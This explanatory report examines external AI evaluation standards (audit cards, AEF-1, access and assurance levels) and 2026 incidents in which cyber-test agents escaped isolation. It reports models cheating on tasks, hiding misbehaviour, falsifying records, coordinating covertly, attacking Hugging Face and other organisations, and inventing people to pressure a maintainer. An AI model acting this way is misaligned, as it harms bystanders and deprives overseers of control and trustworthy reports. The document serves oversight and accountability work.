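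The ethics committee said it would review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before future experiments. The university also announced an investigation into the study and its approval, but no outcome appears to be public. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but had not opened a formal inquiry when Swissinfo spoke to her.

The Zurich team's best argument was that the study needed realistic conditions and would have been unworkable if people had been told about the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that volunteers may respond differently from people who would not volunteer. But the Oxford study hid the AI from people who had agreed to take part, which shows that researchers can get consent without revealing the AI. Its random assignment also allowed a much clearer comparison between humans and AI. According to Pursuit, the Zurich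 team did not account for other bots, trolls or deleted posts, which weakens the claim that the knowledge gained justified the deception.

Hurst would have required the moderators' permission and a debriefing in which participants could withdraw their data. She admitted that she might not have foreseen an AI posing as a trauma therapist or an abuse victim. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) uses the case as an example of how an experiment can comply with formal requirements and still violate ethical norms. However, it is doubtful that the Zurich experiment met even the formal requirements, because the committee never reviewed the final design.

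### Studies run by companies

Companies also experiment on people. In 2014, Facebook faced criticism for secretly altering thousands of users' news feeds to see how their moods changed, and it later admitted that it had gone about the study the wrong way. OpenAI studied the Zurich team's question less intrusively, by testing its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of r/changemyview. The forum's moderators compared this favourably with the Zurich team's covert experiment because OpenAI had not manipulated anyone on the forum.

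Experiments with human participants have become a common way to measure AI persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) discusses several, including one with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. There is not enough evidence to judge whether AI companies' own experiments report ethics review equivalent to the Oxford study's, but this does not mean that companies skip such reviews. A fair comparison would have to establish which committee approved each company study, whether that committee was independent of the company, and whether it could have refused approval.

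## Standards for describing access and independence, early 2026

Reports on model tests can be hard to compare because they leave out details, as company studies do with ethics review. To judge an outside test, a reader needs to know who ran it, what they could examine, how long they had and who approved the report. In 2025 and January 2026, researchers and evaluators proposed four tools for describing these conditions: audit cards, the AEF-1 standard, access levels and AI Assurance Levels. Each measures something different, so a test can do well on one and badly on another.

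### Audit cards

An audit card is a checklist of the context that evaluators should give alongside their results. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, based theirs on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. It covers six kinds of context:

- the evaluators' expertise and background
- what they tested and why, and what would make the results out of date
- how they ran the test and what the scores mean
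- their access to the model, and their time, computing power and funding
- the integrity of the process, including who chose the evaluators and who paid them
- whether anyone independent reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections

Evaluators should justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of their findings. A developer can put this information in a system card, so evaluators don't need a separate document for it.

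Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports that developers and external evaluators published on frontier models between 2023 and 2025. A report got 0 for no information on a topic, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they did it, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity. No report earned a 2 for access or for integrity. On integrity, three reports gave some information about selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, mostly concerning people hired to provide human scores for comparison. The British and American institutes' reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 both scored 0 for integrity. None of the 20 reports gave conditions under which its results would expire.

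Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 laws, standards and company policies, and found few that would have pushed evaluators to disclose more. Eight called for disclosure about integrity, and only two called for disclosure about access and resources.

Audit cards measure disclosure rather than quality, so a report gets full marks for review if its writers admit that nobody reviewed it and explain why. An evaluator could also fill in the card falsely, and Staufer and colleagues accept that outsiders would struggle to verify the answers. They also worry that the extra work could burden small organisations with little time. This concern is fair for a full account of methods and assumptions, but it hardly explains the integrity scores, since an evaluator can state who paid for a test in one sentence.

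### AEF-1

Evaluators wrote AEF-1 themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum planned to release a new standard at its launch event, with speakers from organisations such as METR, SecureBio and the RAND Corporation. On an audit card, evaluators only describe the conditions they worked under, whereas AEF-1 sets minimum conditions.

SecureBio groups the main requirements under five headings: sufficient access and resources, few conflicts of interest, autonomy in the analysis, transparent methods and results, and protection of sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues write that the evaluator must have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Where relevant, AEF-1 also recommends that the developer share the system prompt (standing instructions to the model), information about training, its own test results and the weaknesses it knows about.

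SecureBio's principles are an example of how an evaluator can put these general conditions into practice. SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the product, and for a helpful-only version without filters. It chooses the methods and controls the interpretation of the results. It tells readers if it considers its access inadequate. When it removes confidential or hazardous material from a report, it states whether the removal materially affects the conclusions.

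Some of SecureBio's rules go further than AEF-1. It keeps one set of tasks private and compares a model's scores on them with its scores on tasks that others have seen. A large difference would suggest that the model had learned the answers in advance. Developers receive only summary scores, so they can't train the model to do better on particular questions. In 2026, Google took part in a pilot with a similar aim, built around the AILuminate benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google DeepMind researchers who wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expected this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments.

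AEF-1 is a minimum standard, so an evaluator gets no credit for exceeding it. It also relies on the word "sufficient", and Charnock and colleagues object that it doesn't specify when an evaluator needs each type of access. An evaluator can disclose poor conditions and still publish, as SecureBio did after its four business days with GPT-6 Astra. Readers who know that a test followed AEF-1 therefore know something about the evaluator's conduct, but not how deep the test went.

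### Access levels

Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access, each combining three things an evaluator needs: model access (black-box, grey-box or white-box), information about the model, and time. The information covers the training data, the set-up of the finished product, and the developer's own tests and safety measures.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Suggested use |
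|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including checkpoints, a helpful-only version, written reasoning and filters that can be switched off | Topics in the training data, system prompt, the developer's assertions about its own tests, design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including further training on the evaluator's data and the probabilities of each word | As AL1, plus tool settings and detailed methods of the developer's tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
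| AL3 | White-box | As AL2, plus the make-up of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and staff access rules | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

The paper says the levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice, but acknowledges that others could read the code differently.

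Many well-known outside tests would not reach even AL1, the lowest level, despite its description as "minimal", because most of the testing windows that developers disclosed in 2025 lasted one to three weeks. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless consider AL2 "clearly within reach", because they think it unlikely to create serious security risks and expect existing technical and legal protections to deal with any that remain. They found no case of an outsider getting white-box access to a closed model. They wrote that no developer appeared to have allowed more than 20 business days of access, although xAI had reported more than five weeks for its unnamed evaluators.

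More model access, information or time can't fully make up for a lack of the others. Some hidden flaws are very hard to find without seeing inside the model, even for an evaluator who has all the training data, and an evaluator with only a few days would not have time to read a large file of internal reports. Charnock and colleagues allow for developers giving more of one than of another, but the scheme has no clear level for a test in which the evaluator had grey-box access for three days. It is therefore better to report model access, information and time separately than to combine them into one number.

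The levels also do not cover a tester's independence. A contractor could have AL3 access and still need the developer's permission to publish anything. The levels apply only to tests for dangerous abilities, so they were not designed for tests of whether a model deceives its users.

Developers often limit access because they fear leaks, and evaluators then lack the information they need. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, published by RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) map six types of access, from sending queries to reaching the developer's computing infrastructure, against seven security risks. The risks include theft of the model, accidental exposure of secrets, stolen login details and access that persists after it should have ended. For each risk, they propose technical, procedural or contractual protections and assign them to the developer,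 the evaluator or both.

This gives an evaluator a way to respond when a developer refuses access. If the developer objects to sharing internals because someone might steal the model, the two can discuss protections against theft instead of arguing about access in general. Hurel and colleagues also want common terms for the levels of access, shared security practices and regular revision as threats change. The severity ratings are only indicative. They came from three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers, and Google supported the project. The paper covers private evaluators and independent researchers, not government regulators.

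### AI Assurance Levels

Even an evaluator with excellent access might examine the wrong system or rely on false statements. Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how far an audit rules out such errors and, at the upper levels, deliberate deception. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which published the levels as its founding framework, according to MINT.

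| Level | Typical length | What the evaluator examines | What the audit can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system through an API, in several versions, with some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Several systems with grey-box access, samples of training logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Problems in areas not sampled, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
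| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models with white-box access, and any process or decision in the company | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

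Brundage and colleagues attach very high uncertainty to these costs.

The levels differ mainly in how much the evaluator takes on trust. At AAL-1, the evaluator largely accepts what the company says. At AAL-2, the evaluator repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it is testing is the one customers use. AAL-3 adds a record of the company's computing power, which should reveal a large undisclosed training run. At AAL-4, evaluators assume that a well-funded company is actively trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues borrowed this standard from arms control treaty verification and think it might one day be needed to check an agreement between the United States and China.

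The levels also apply to the whole company, whereas access levels describe the test of a model. Brundage and colleagues give several reasons for this. A company may have a well-protected public product and a riskier model that only its staff use. It may loosen a filter or add a tool after the test. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A thief may be able to copy the model from a poorly protected server even if the public product is secure. In each case, an evaluator could assess the examined system correctly and still miss the danger.

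A high level doesn't mean that a company is safe, since an AAL-3 audit could establish with great confidence that its safeguards are very poor. Audits also need safety standards to assess companies against, which the levels don't supply. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, but they don't settle which companies need which level.

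### Practice at the end of 2025

Practice fell far short of these goals. Brundage and colleagues concluded that auditing in their sense did not yet exist as of December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. Only a few got earlier or deeper access, and it was still mostly black-box. Developers sometimes mentioned outside tests without naming the evaluator, and they seldom let evaluators reassess updated models. Evaluators rarely examined a company's safety culture or decision-making. Participation was voluntary and concentrated among a few developers, under confidential contracts that varied from case to case.

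There were promising exceptions. UK AISI and CAISI had obtained deeper access in some of their work with developers. Brundage and colleagues also regarded METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report as one of the first audits at AAL-1, the lowest level of their scale, which was as far as the best practice at the time had reached.

They considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible. Part of the problem is technical. An evaluator can't rule out a secret training run without a reliable account of the company's computing power, which is hard to produce. Deep access also requires ways to examine secrets without copying them. Anthropic and UK AISI had tried secure hardware and software for this, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. The other obstacles are organisational. A company would have to let evaluators examine any area of concern for years, and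 someone other than the company would have to fund the work.

Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 might be ready by early to mid-2026, AAL-3 by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027. They described the AAL-3 and AAL-4 dates as uncertain and conditional on significant investment starting soon. All three dates are rough guesses, and the paper gives no evidence that a company would agree to such an audit once the tools existed.

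These proposals warrant some caution because the contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and AVERI, organisations that could carry out the audits or benefit from demand for them. The literature is also small. Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is an author of the papers on audit cards, access levels and AI Assurance Levels, so their shared conclusion that outside access is poor is not entirely independent. But the low scores for disclosure come from public documents that anyone can check.

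### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a good case for applying all four tools because METR was unusually frank about its testing conditions. METR had API access to the final checkpoint, a helpful-only version and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also gave it a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent, and shared some benchmark scores and information about incidents inside the company.

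METR wanted to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of human work) that a model can complete half the time. The model cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using prohibited strategies, and METR detected this more often than with any public model it had tested in the same set-up. The result therefore depended on how METR counted these attempts.

METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. Counting the attempts as successes gave over 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

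METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on benchmark scores from OpenAI, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion may well be right, but METR, an independent evaluator, relied partly on evidence from the company under test because its own measurement had failed.

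### Placing the test on the scales

METR had black-box access to the model, which corresponds to AL1, but AL1 also requires at least 20 business days and a good deal of information about training and safeguards. METR did not report how long it had, and did not list the training data or the system prompt among what OpenAI provided, so a reader can't confirm that the test reached AL1.

The test was closest to assurance level AAL-1, because METR tested one system through an API and relied partly on information from OpenAI. But AAL-1 also includes some examination of the organisation, such as interviews with key staff about who makes decisions, and METR reported no such examination. The test did not reach AAL-2, which requires grey-box access and repeating some of the developer's own tests.

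METR would do well on an audit card for explaining what it tested, how it scored the results and why they were uncertain. It also disclosed its confidentiality agreement and OpenAI's power to approve the report, which is more than most of the 20 reports in Staufer and colleagues' survey disclosed about integrity. The report omits how long the test took, whether METR received payment or free credits for this work, what qualifications the testers had, and whether anyone besides OpenAI reviewed it. METR has a general policy of taking no money for evaluations, but the report doesn't include it.

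AEF-1 raises the harder issue of who controlled the conclusions. METR explained in a footnote that it and OpenAI had informally agreed that the review would cover only confidentiality and intellectual property. The review did not change METR's conclusions or tone. METR could freely publish any part that depended only on public information, but OpenAI could legally have stopped it from sharing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to interpret the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

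Under SecureBio's principles, a developer may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. METR had a similar informal understanding but no legal right to enforce it. The two arrangements produce the same report if the developer behaves well, but the results can differ when a finding threatens an expensive release, which is when readers most need the evaluator to be independent. Only the contract would show exactly how far OpenAI's power extended, and it is not public.

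METR still considered the test an excellent step forward, and argued that evaluators and developers could try new methods more easily without a formal oversight relationship. This is a reasonable defence of an experiment, but it is less reasonable to cite such an experiment as proof that a model had independent oversight, and METR was careful not to do so.

METR also identified a limit that a longer test would not remove. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported this. If a later model appeared to misbehave much less, it might be better behaved, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that an ordinary pre-deployment test can't determine which, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. This reasoning supports something like AAL-3, a level far above the access METR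 itself had.

### Apollo's refusal

In early 2026, Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In preliminary tests, the model's output often included remarks that it was being evaluated. Apollo thought it would therefore learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken too long.

Brundage and colleagues give an example of an AAL-1 conclusion in which an evaluator with three weeks of API access "found no evidence" that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Apollo could have published a similar, more comforting statement about misconduct by Opus 4.6. It might have been accurate, but many readers would have taken it as a sign that the model was safe, and Apollo prevented that mistake by refusing to publish one.

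None of the four tools works well when an evaluator declines to reach a conclusion. Apollo's access would be rated at the same level whether or not it reached one, and an assurance level describes confidence in a finding, which Apollo did not make. An audit card comes closest because it has room for limitations. It would help if developers had to report every outside test they began, including those that ended without a result, because readers who see only finished assessments can't tell how often evaluators gave up.

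### Guidance from OpenAI and from governments

Two documents from the middle of 2026 focus on whether a test measures what it is supposed to. OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* in May, a month before METR's test. It asks evaluators to state whether they are testing the claim that a model has an ability, that a safeguard works, or that one model is better than another. It also asks them to describe the tasks, the exact system, the methods they used to bring out its best performance, and how many attempts and how much computing power the model was allowed.

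These details can change a result substantially. In one set of UK AISI's cyber tests, letting a model process ten times as much text improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit tested. OpenAI argues that when performance is still rising, the score is only a lower bound on the model's ability, and that evaluators should say so.

The playbook also lists five problems that can distort a score: cheating, refusals, test questions the model has already seen, broken tasks, and deliberate underperformance. Evaluators should look for each and explain how it affected the result. In METR's earlier test of GPT-5.4, for example, the time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 once METR stopped counting successes achieved by cheating. By this standard, METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol was very good, because it showed how much the estimate depended on a single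 choice, which none of the tools for describing access would have revealed.

Another example in the playbook is Apollo's test of GPT-5.5. Apollo led the model to believe that a high score might cause its developer to remove abilities or block its release. GPT-5.5 answered correctly anyway, but it showed moderate or strong signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of the samples. Apollo reported both findings, whereas it declined to draw a conclusion about Opus 4.6. Either approach can be honest, provided readers are told that the model showed signs of recognising the test.

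OpenAI asks those who test its models' abilities to run at least one baseline through Codex, because many customers use the model that way and a simpler set-up could make it look less capable than it is. This is sensible for measuring ability, but it makes evaluators depend on another OpenAI product. The larger weakness is that OpenAI's playbook covers what evaluators should tell readers about the test, but not what developers should grant evaluators, including rights to publish, payment, independence and a set number of days. OpenAI controls most of these conditions when it hires or admits an evaluator. The playbook also leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, which was Apollo's problem.

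In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued its own guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network consists of ten governments and public bodies, including the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. Formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, it now concentrates on the science of measurement. UK AISI described the document as the network's first guidance on best practice and said it was meant to support the growing number of external evaluators.

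The guidance explains step by step how a new evaluator can run an automated test. The evaluator defines the ability to be tested, chooses an existing set of tasks, and checks whether they measure that ability and are hard enough to distinguish between models. The evaluator then finds instructions and settings that bring out the model's best performance, and records every change. If another AI model grades the answers, the evaluator should compare a sample of its grades with human judgements. The network also warns that people who automate their grading may start to measure what a machine can score easily instead of what they wanted to know.

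The two documents agree on much of this, but they cover different kinds of tests. OpenAI wrote mainly about agents that use tools over many steps. The network's guidance excludes agents, attacks on safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results. It is therefore useful for tests such as SecureBio's sets of biology questions. It does not cover METR's long software tasks or Apollo's tests for deception, which are among the tests developers rely on when they argue that a frontier model is safe to release.

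Like OpenAI's playbook, the guidance has no section on access or independence. According to UK AISI, the network's members have discussed a common template for evaluators' reports but left open how flexible it should be and what information evaluators should share.

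## When the tests themselves went wrong, summer 2026

An evaluator can harm people who have nothing to do with a test, even when it measures the right ability and reports the result honestly. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and UK AISI all disclosed that models had acted against real people or organisations during cybersecurity tests.

In a typical test of this kind, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to find a hidden piece of data, called the flag. Testers switch off the usual safety filters to see the model's full ability, so the main protection for everyone else is the sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. A more capable model needs a stronger sandbox, but testers don't know how capable a model is until they have run the test.

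### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI itself ran the test behind the largest of these incidents, giving tens of thousands of AI agents tasks from the ExploitGym set of hacking problems. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

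OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but OpenAI reports that on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted its cyber tests on July 7. The leaders of the response had not realized that agents were communicating with each other. OpenAI also had software that checks models' written reasoning for misconduct, but did not run it on these tests.

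Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, stopped it and announced it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, an alert drew OpenAI's attention to agents' activity inside its own research systems. Staff connected this activity with the attack on Hugging Face on July 20 and told the company that day. In its first public announcement, on July 21, OpenAI wrote that its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity. The team had discovered the activity inside OpenAI's systems on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and three days after Hugging Face made it public.

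Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face published its own 23-page account in late July, with contributions from OpenAI. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive also wanted OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others in the industry to study.

### A shared fault at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 23, it began reviewing 141,006 test runs and stopped all its cyber tests. By the next day, it had found three cases in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces all three to test environments from Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. Anthropic had told the models that they had no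 internet access, but they did, and neither company knew. In the case with the most serious impact, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.

Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations on July 27, then informed the public on July 30. It stressed that it had found the cases through its own review, and that the two organisations it had reached had not noticed anything. The review deserves credit for that, but the earliest of the three cases dated from April, which reflects badly on the supervision of the tests.

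A fourth case, earlier than the others, happened in January. Anthropic missed it in July because its automated search skipped a set of records. Staff found it in August while assembling material for METR's outside investigation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

By September, Anthropic had also changed its explanation. In July, it had described the cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. After rerunning parts of the records with altered evidence, its staff concluded that the models had tended to dismiss signs that their surroundings were real, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. Its pre-release testing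 had not led it to expect misconduct this severe either. A developer's first account of an incident is therefore best treated as provisional, even if the developer is candid.

Meta's case came from the same fault. On August 5, the company confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In a statement to CNN quoted by Willison (2026), Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Irregular replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed the week before and that it had no open issues left, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

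The two customers gave different accounts of who was responsible. Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. Meta attributed the error to Irregular alone. Only the contracts would show who had to check the internet connection. Irregular's environment exposed outsiders to the models of two competing developers. When developers share a few specialist evaluators, one evaluator's mistake can affect several of them.

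Google confirmed in September that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests, and The Indian Express reported that there were three such companies. It is unclear who was responsible for isolating those tests or who noticed the problem.

### Open internet access at UK AISI

UK AISI had deliberately connected its test to the internet, because a human attacker would have internet access too. It had also switched off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

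The behaviour began on July 25. The institute's security team noticed it on July 28 through general monitoring, because nobody had set up live monitoring of the test. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour, and the institute published its account on August 4. UK AISI responded much faster than OpenAI, though it had far fewer runs to examine. The institute accepted that it had judged open internet access a tolerable risk with earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

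The exercise was partly to blame, because faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. METR found a similar pressure in OpenAI's test, where many agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the permitted way and looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI's playbook for evaluators had listed broken tasks as a cause of distorted scores, and these incidents suggest that such tasks are also a safety hazard.

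The table compares the cases, apart from Google's.

| Case | Who ran the test | Who was responsible for isolation | Who noticed | When outsiders learned | Who investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | OpenAI | OpenAI | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16; OpenAI admitted its role on July 21 | OpenAI, with the security firm CrowdStrike; Hugging Face; METR and Redwood Research |
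| Anthropic, first three cases, from April | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | Anthropic and Irregular | Anthropic, in July | Affected organisations from July 27, the public on July 30 | Anthropic, with Irregular; METR under an agreement |
| Anthropic, fourth case, January | Anthropic, in an environment from the same partner | Anthropic and the partner | Anthropic, in August | September | Anthropic; METR under the same agreement |
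| Meta | Meta, using Irregular | Irregular, according to Meta | Unclear | August 5 | Meta |
| UK AISI, July | UK AISI | UK AISI, which allowed internet access | UK AISI | August 4; GitHub, the platform involved, shortly before | UK AISI; METR review planned |

Nobody outside these organisations monitored the tests as they ran. Afterwards, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI all asked METR to investigate, though METR also depends on developers for access to their models. No public body had a standing role in investigating such incidents, so each organisation at fault chose its own investigator and negotiated the terms.

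### Six days inside OpenAI

Three people carried out the outside investigation of the Hugging Face case: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29. The plan was for two days on OpenAI's premises, but the company invited them back for two more days on August 5 and again on August 15, for a total of six.

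The agreement limited them to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the question about ExploitGym. OpenAI also set the period, June 26 to July 13, which left out the message boards of May and the later attack on its own systems.

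The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned remedies. They also could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. METR had recently argued for investigations that trace root causes and test whether a developer's remedies would work. According to The Decoder, it acknowledged that these could take weeks or months and that a narrower inquiry could supply basic facts sooner. The OpenAI inquiry was of this narrower kind, and it could reveal much more about the agents than about how the company had supervised them.

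On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 records of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They objected in a draft that this selection was incomplete. OpenAI then supplied 1,196 records chosen by a simpler rule, whether the agent had used the main message board. To check this larger set, the investigators tried to find the agents that had written 100 randomly chosen messages. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. This is some of the best evidence in the report, because the investigators could test for themselves how complete OpenAI's data was.

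The investigators also couldn't run experiments on the main model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers, or search OpenAI's systems directly. They could request more data, though, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Some agents had falsified small parts of their own records, and the investigators could not rule out undetected tampering.

### AI as the investigators' reader

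The three investigators had six days to review more than a thousand very long records, which was too many to read themselves. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only some of it by hand.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in this approach. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents whose records it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators worried that this had led them to view the agents too charitably, or to overestimate how impressive and well coordinated they were. They did not see GPT-5.6 Sol lie to them, but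 were not confident that they would have noticed.

After publication, Greenblatt wrote more bluntly that the AI's output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, Mother Jones reports. The investigators still argued that the work would have been completely infeasible in the time without AI. That argument is a convincing defence of their choice to use AI, but it also supports the critics' complaint that OpenAI gave the investigators too little time. With more weeks or more staff, they could have checked more of the analysis, or compared it with analysis by a model that had no part in the incident.

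### Was the investigation independent?

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 over the six days. OpenAI agreed in advance that the investigators could give a general description of the scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from their report.

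OpenAI used this power to limit direct quotations from the models' reasoning. The investigators' private report contained more than 100, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some background on how it had trained and used the main model. According to a statement on the first page, it removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. OpenAI also commented on the draft more generally, and the investigators changed some of its emphasis and tone.

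Critics objected that a report written on these terms was not independent. OpenAI had set the period, agreed on the questions, supplied the data and kept the right to remove passages, and it could decline to invite the same people next time. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, argued that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what it covered.

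Brundage and colleagues had warned that evaluators might soften their findings to protect their access, and the investigators acknowledged in a footnote that such pressure had affected their work, at least at the margins. They wrote that METR relies on good working relationships with companies, and that they were aware they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive claims.

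Even so, the investigators did more than repeat OpenAI's account. OpenAI had announced in July that its agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, but the investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. They also published figures on the scale of the attack that reflected poorly on OpenAI. Within its stated limits, their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but not that OpenAI's own technical report, published the same day, August 26, is accurate. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand or agreed to check it.

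Anthropic later gave METR more generous terms for its four cases. The initial agreement ran for eight weeks, covered records from outside the period of the incidents, and let employees share confidential information. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary, although both sides had to agree to any extension. In the autumn, OpenAI promised outsiders closer access.

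### New rules for isolating tests

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models. It resumed them once it had new rules for every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the main ones:

- The test runs in a hardened sandbox without internet access by default, and the evaluator confirms this before every evaluation.
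- The evaluator looks for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close human supervision, before starting the test.
- The evaluator checks that the task has a solution.
- The instructions specify which targets and actions are allowed.
- A monitor follows the run as it happens, alerts a person and ends the exercise if the model goes out of bounds.

Anthropic also wants evaluators to phrase limits as orders rather than as facts. An order such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone leaves a connection open by mistake. If the model was instead told "You do not have internet access", that statement is now false, and the model may conclude that whatever it reaches must be part of the simulation.

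If a test needs the internet, the evaluator has to work out with Anthropic whether they can reliably stop a run that goes wrong. This gives the developer more influence over an outsider's methods, which evaluators have generally tried to keep to themselves. That is a reasonable tradeoff for protecting bystanders, as long as the discussion is limited to containment and doesn't cover what the evaluator may ask or conclude.

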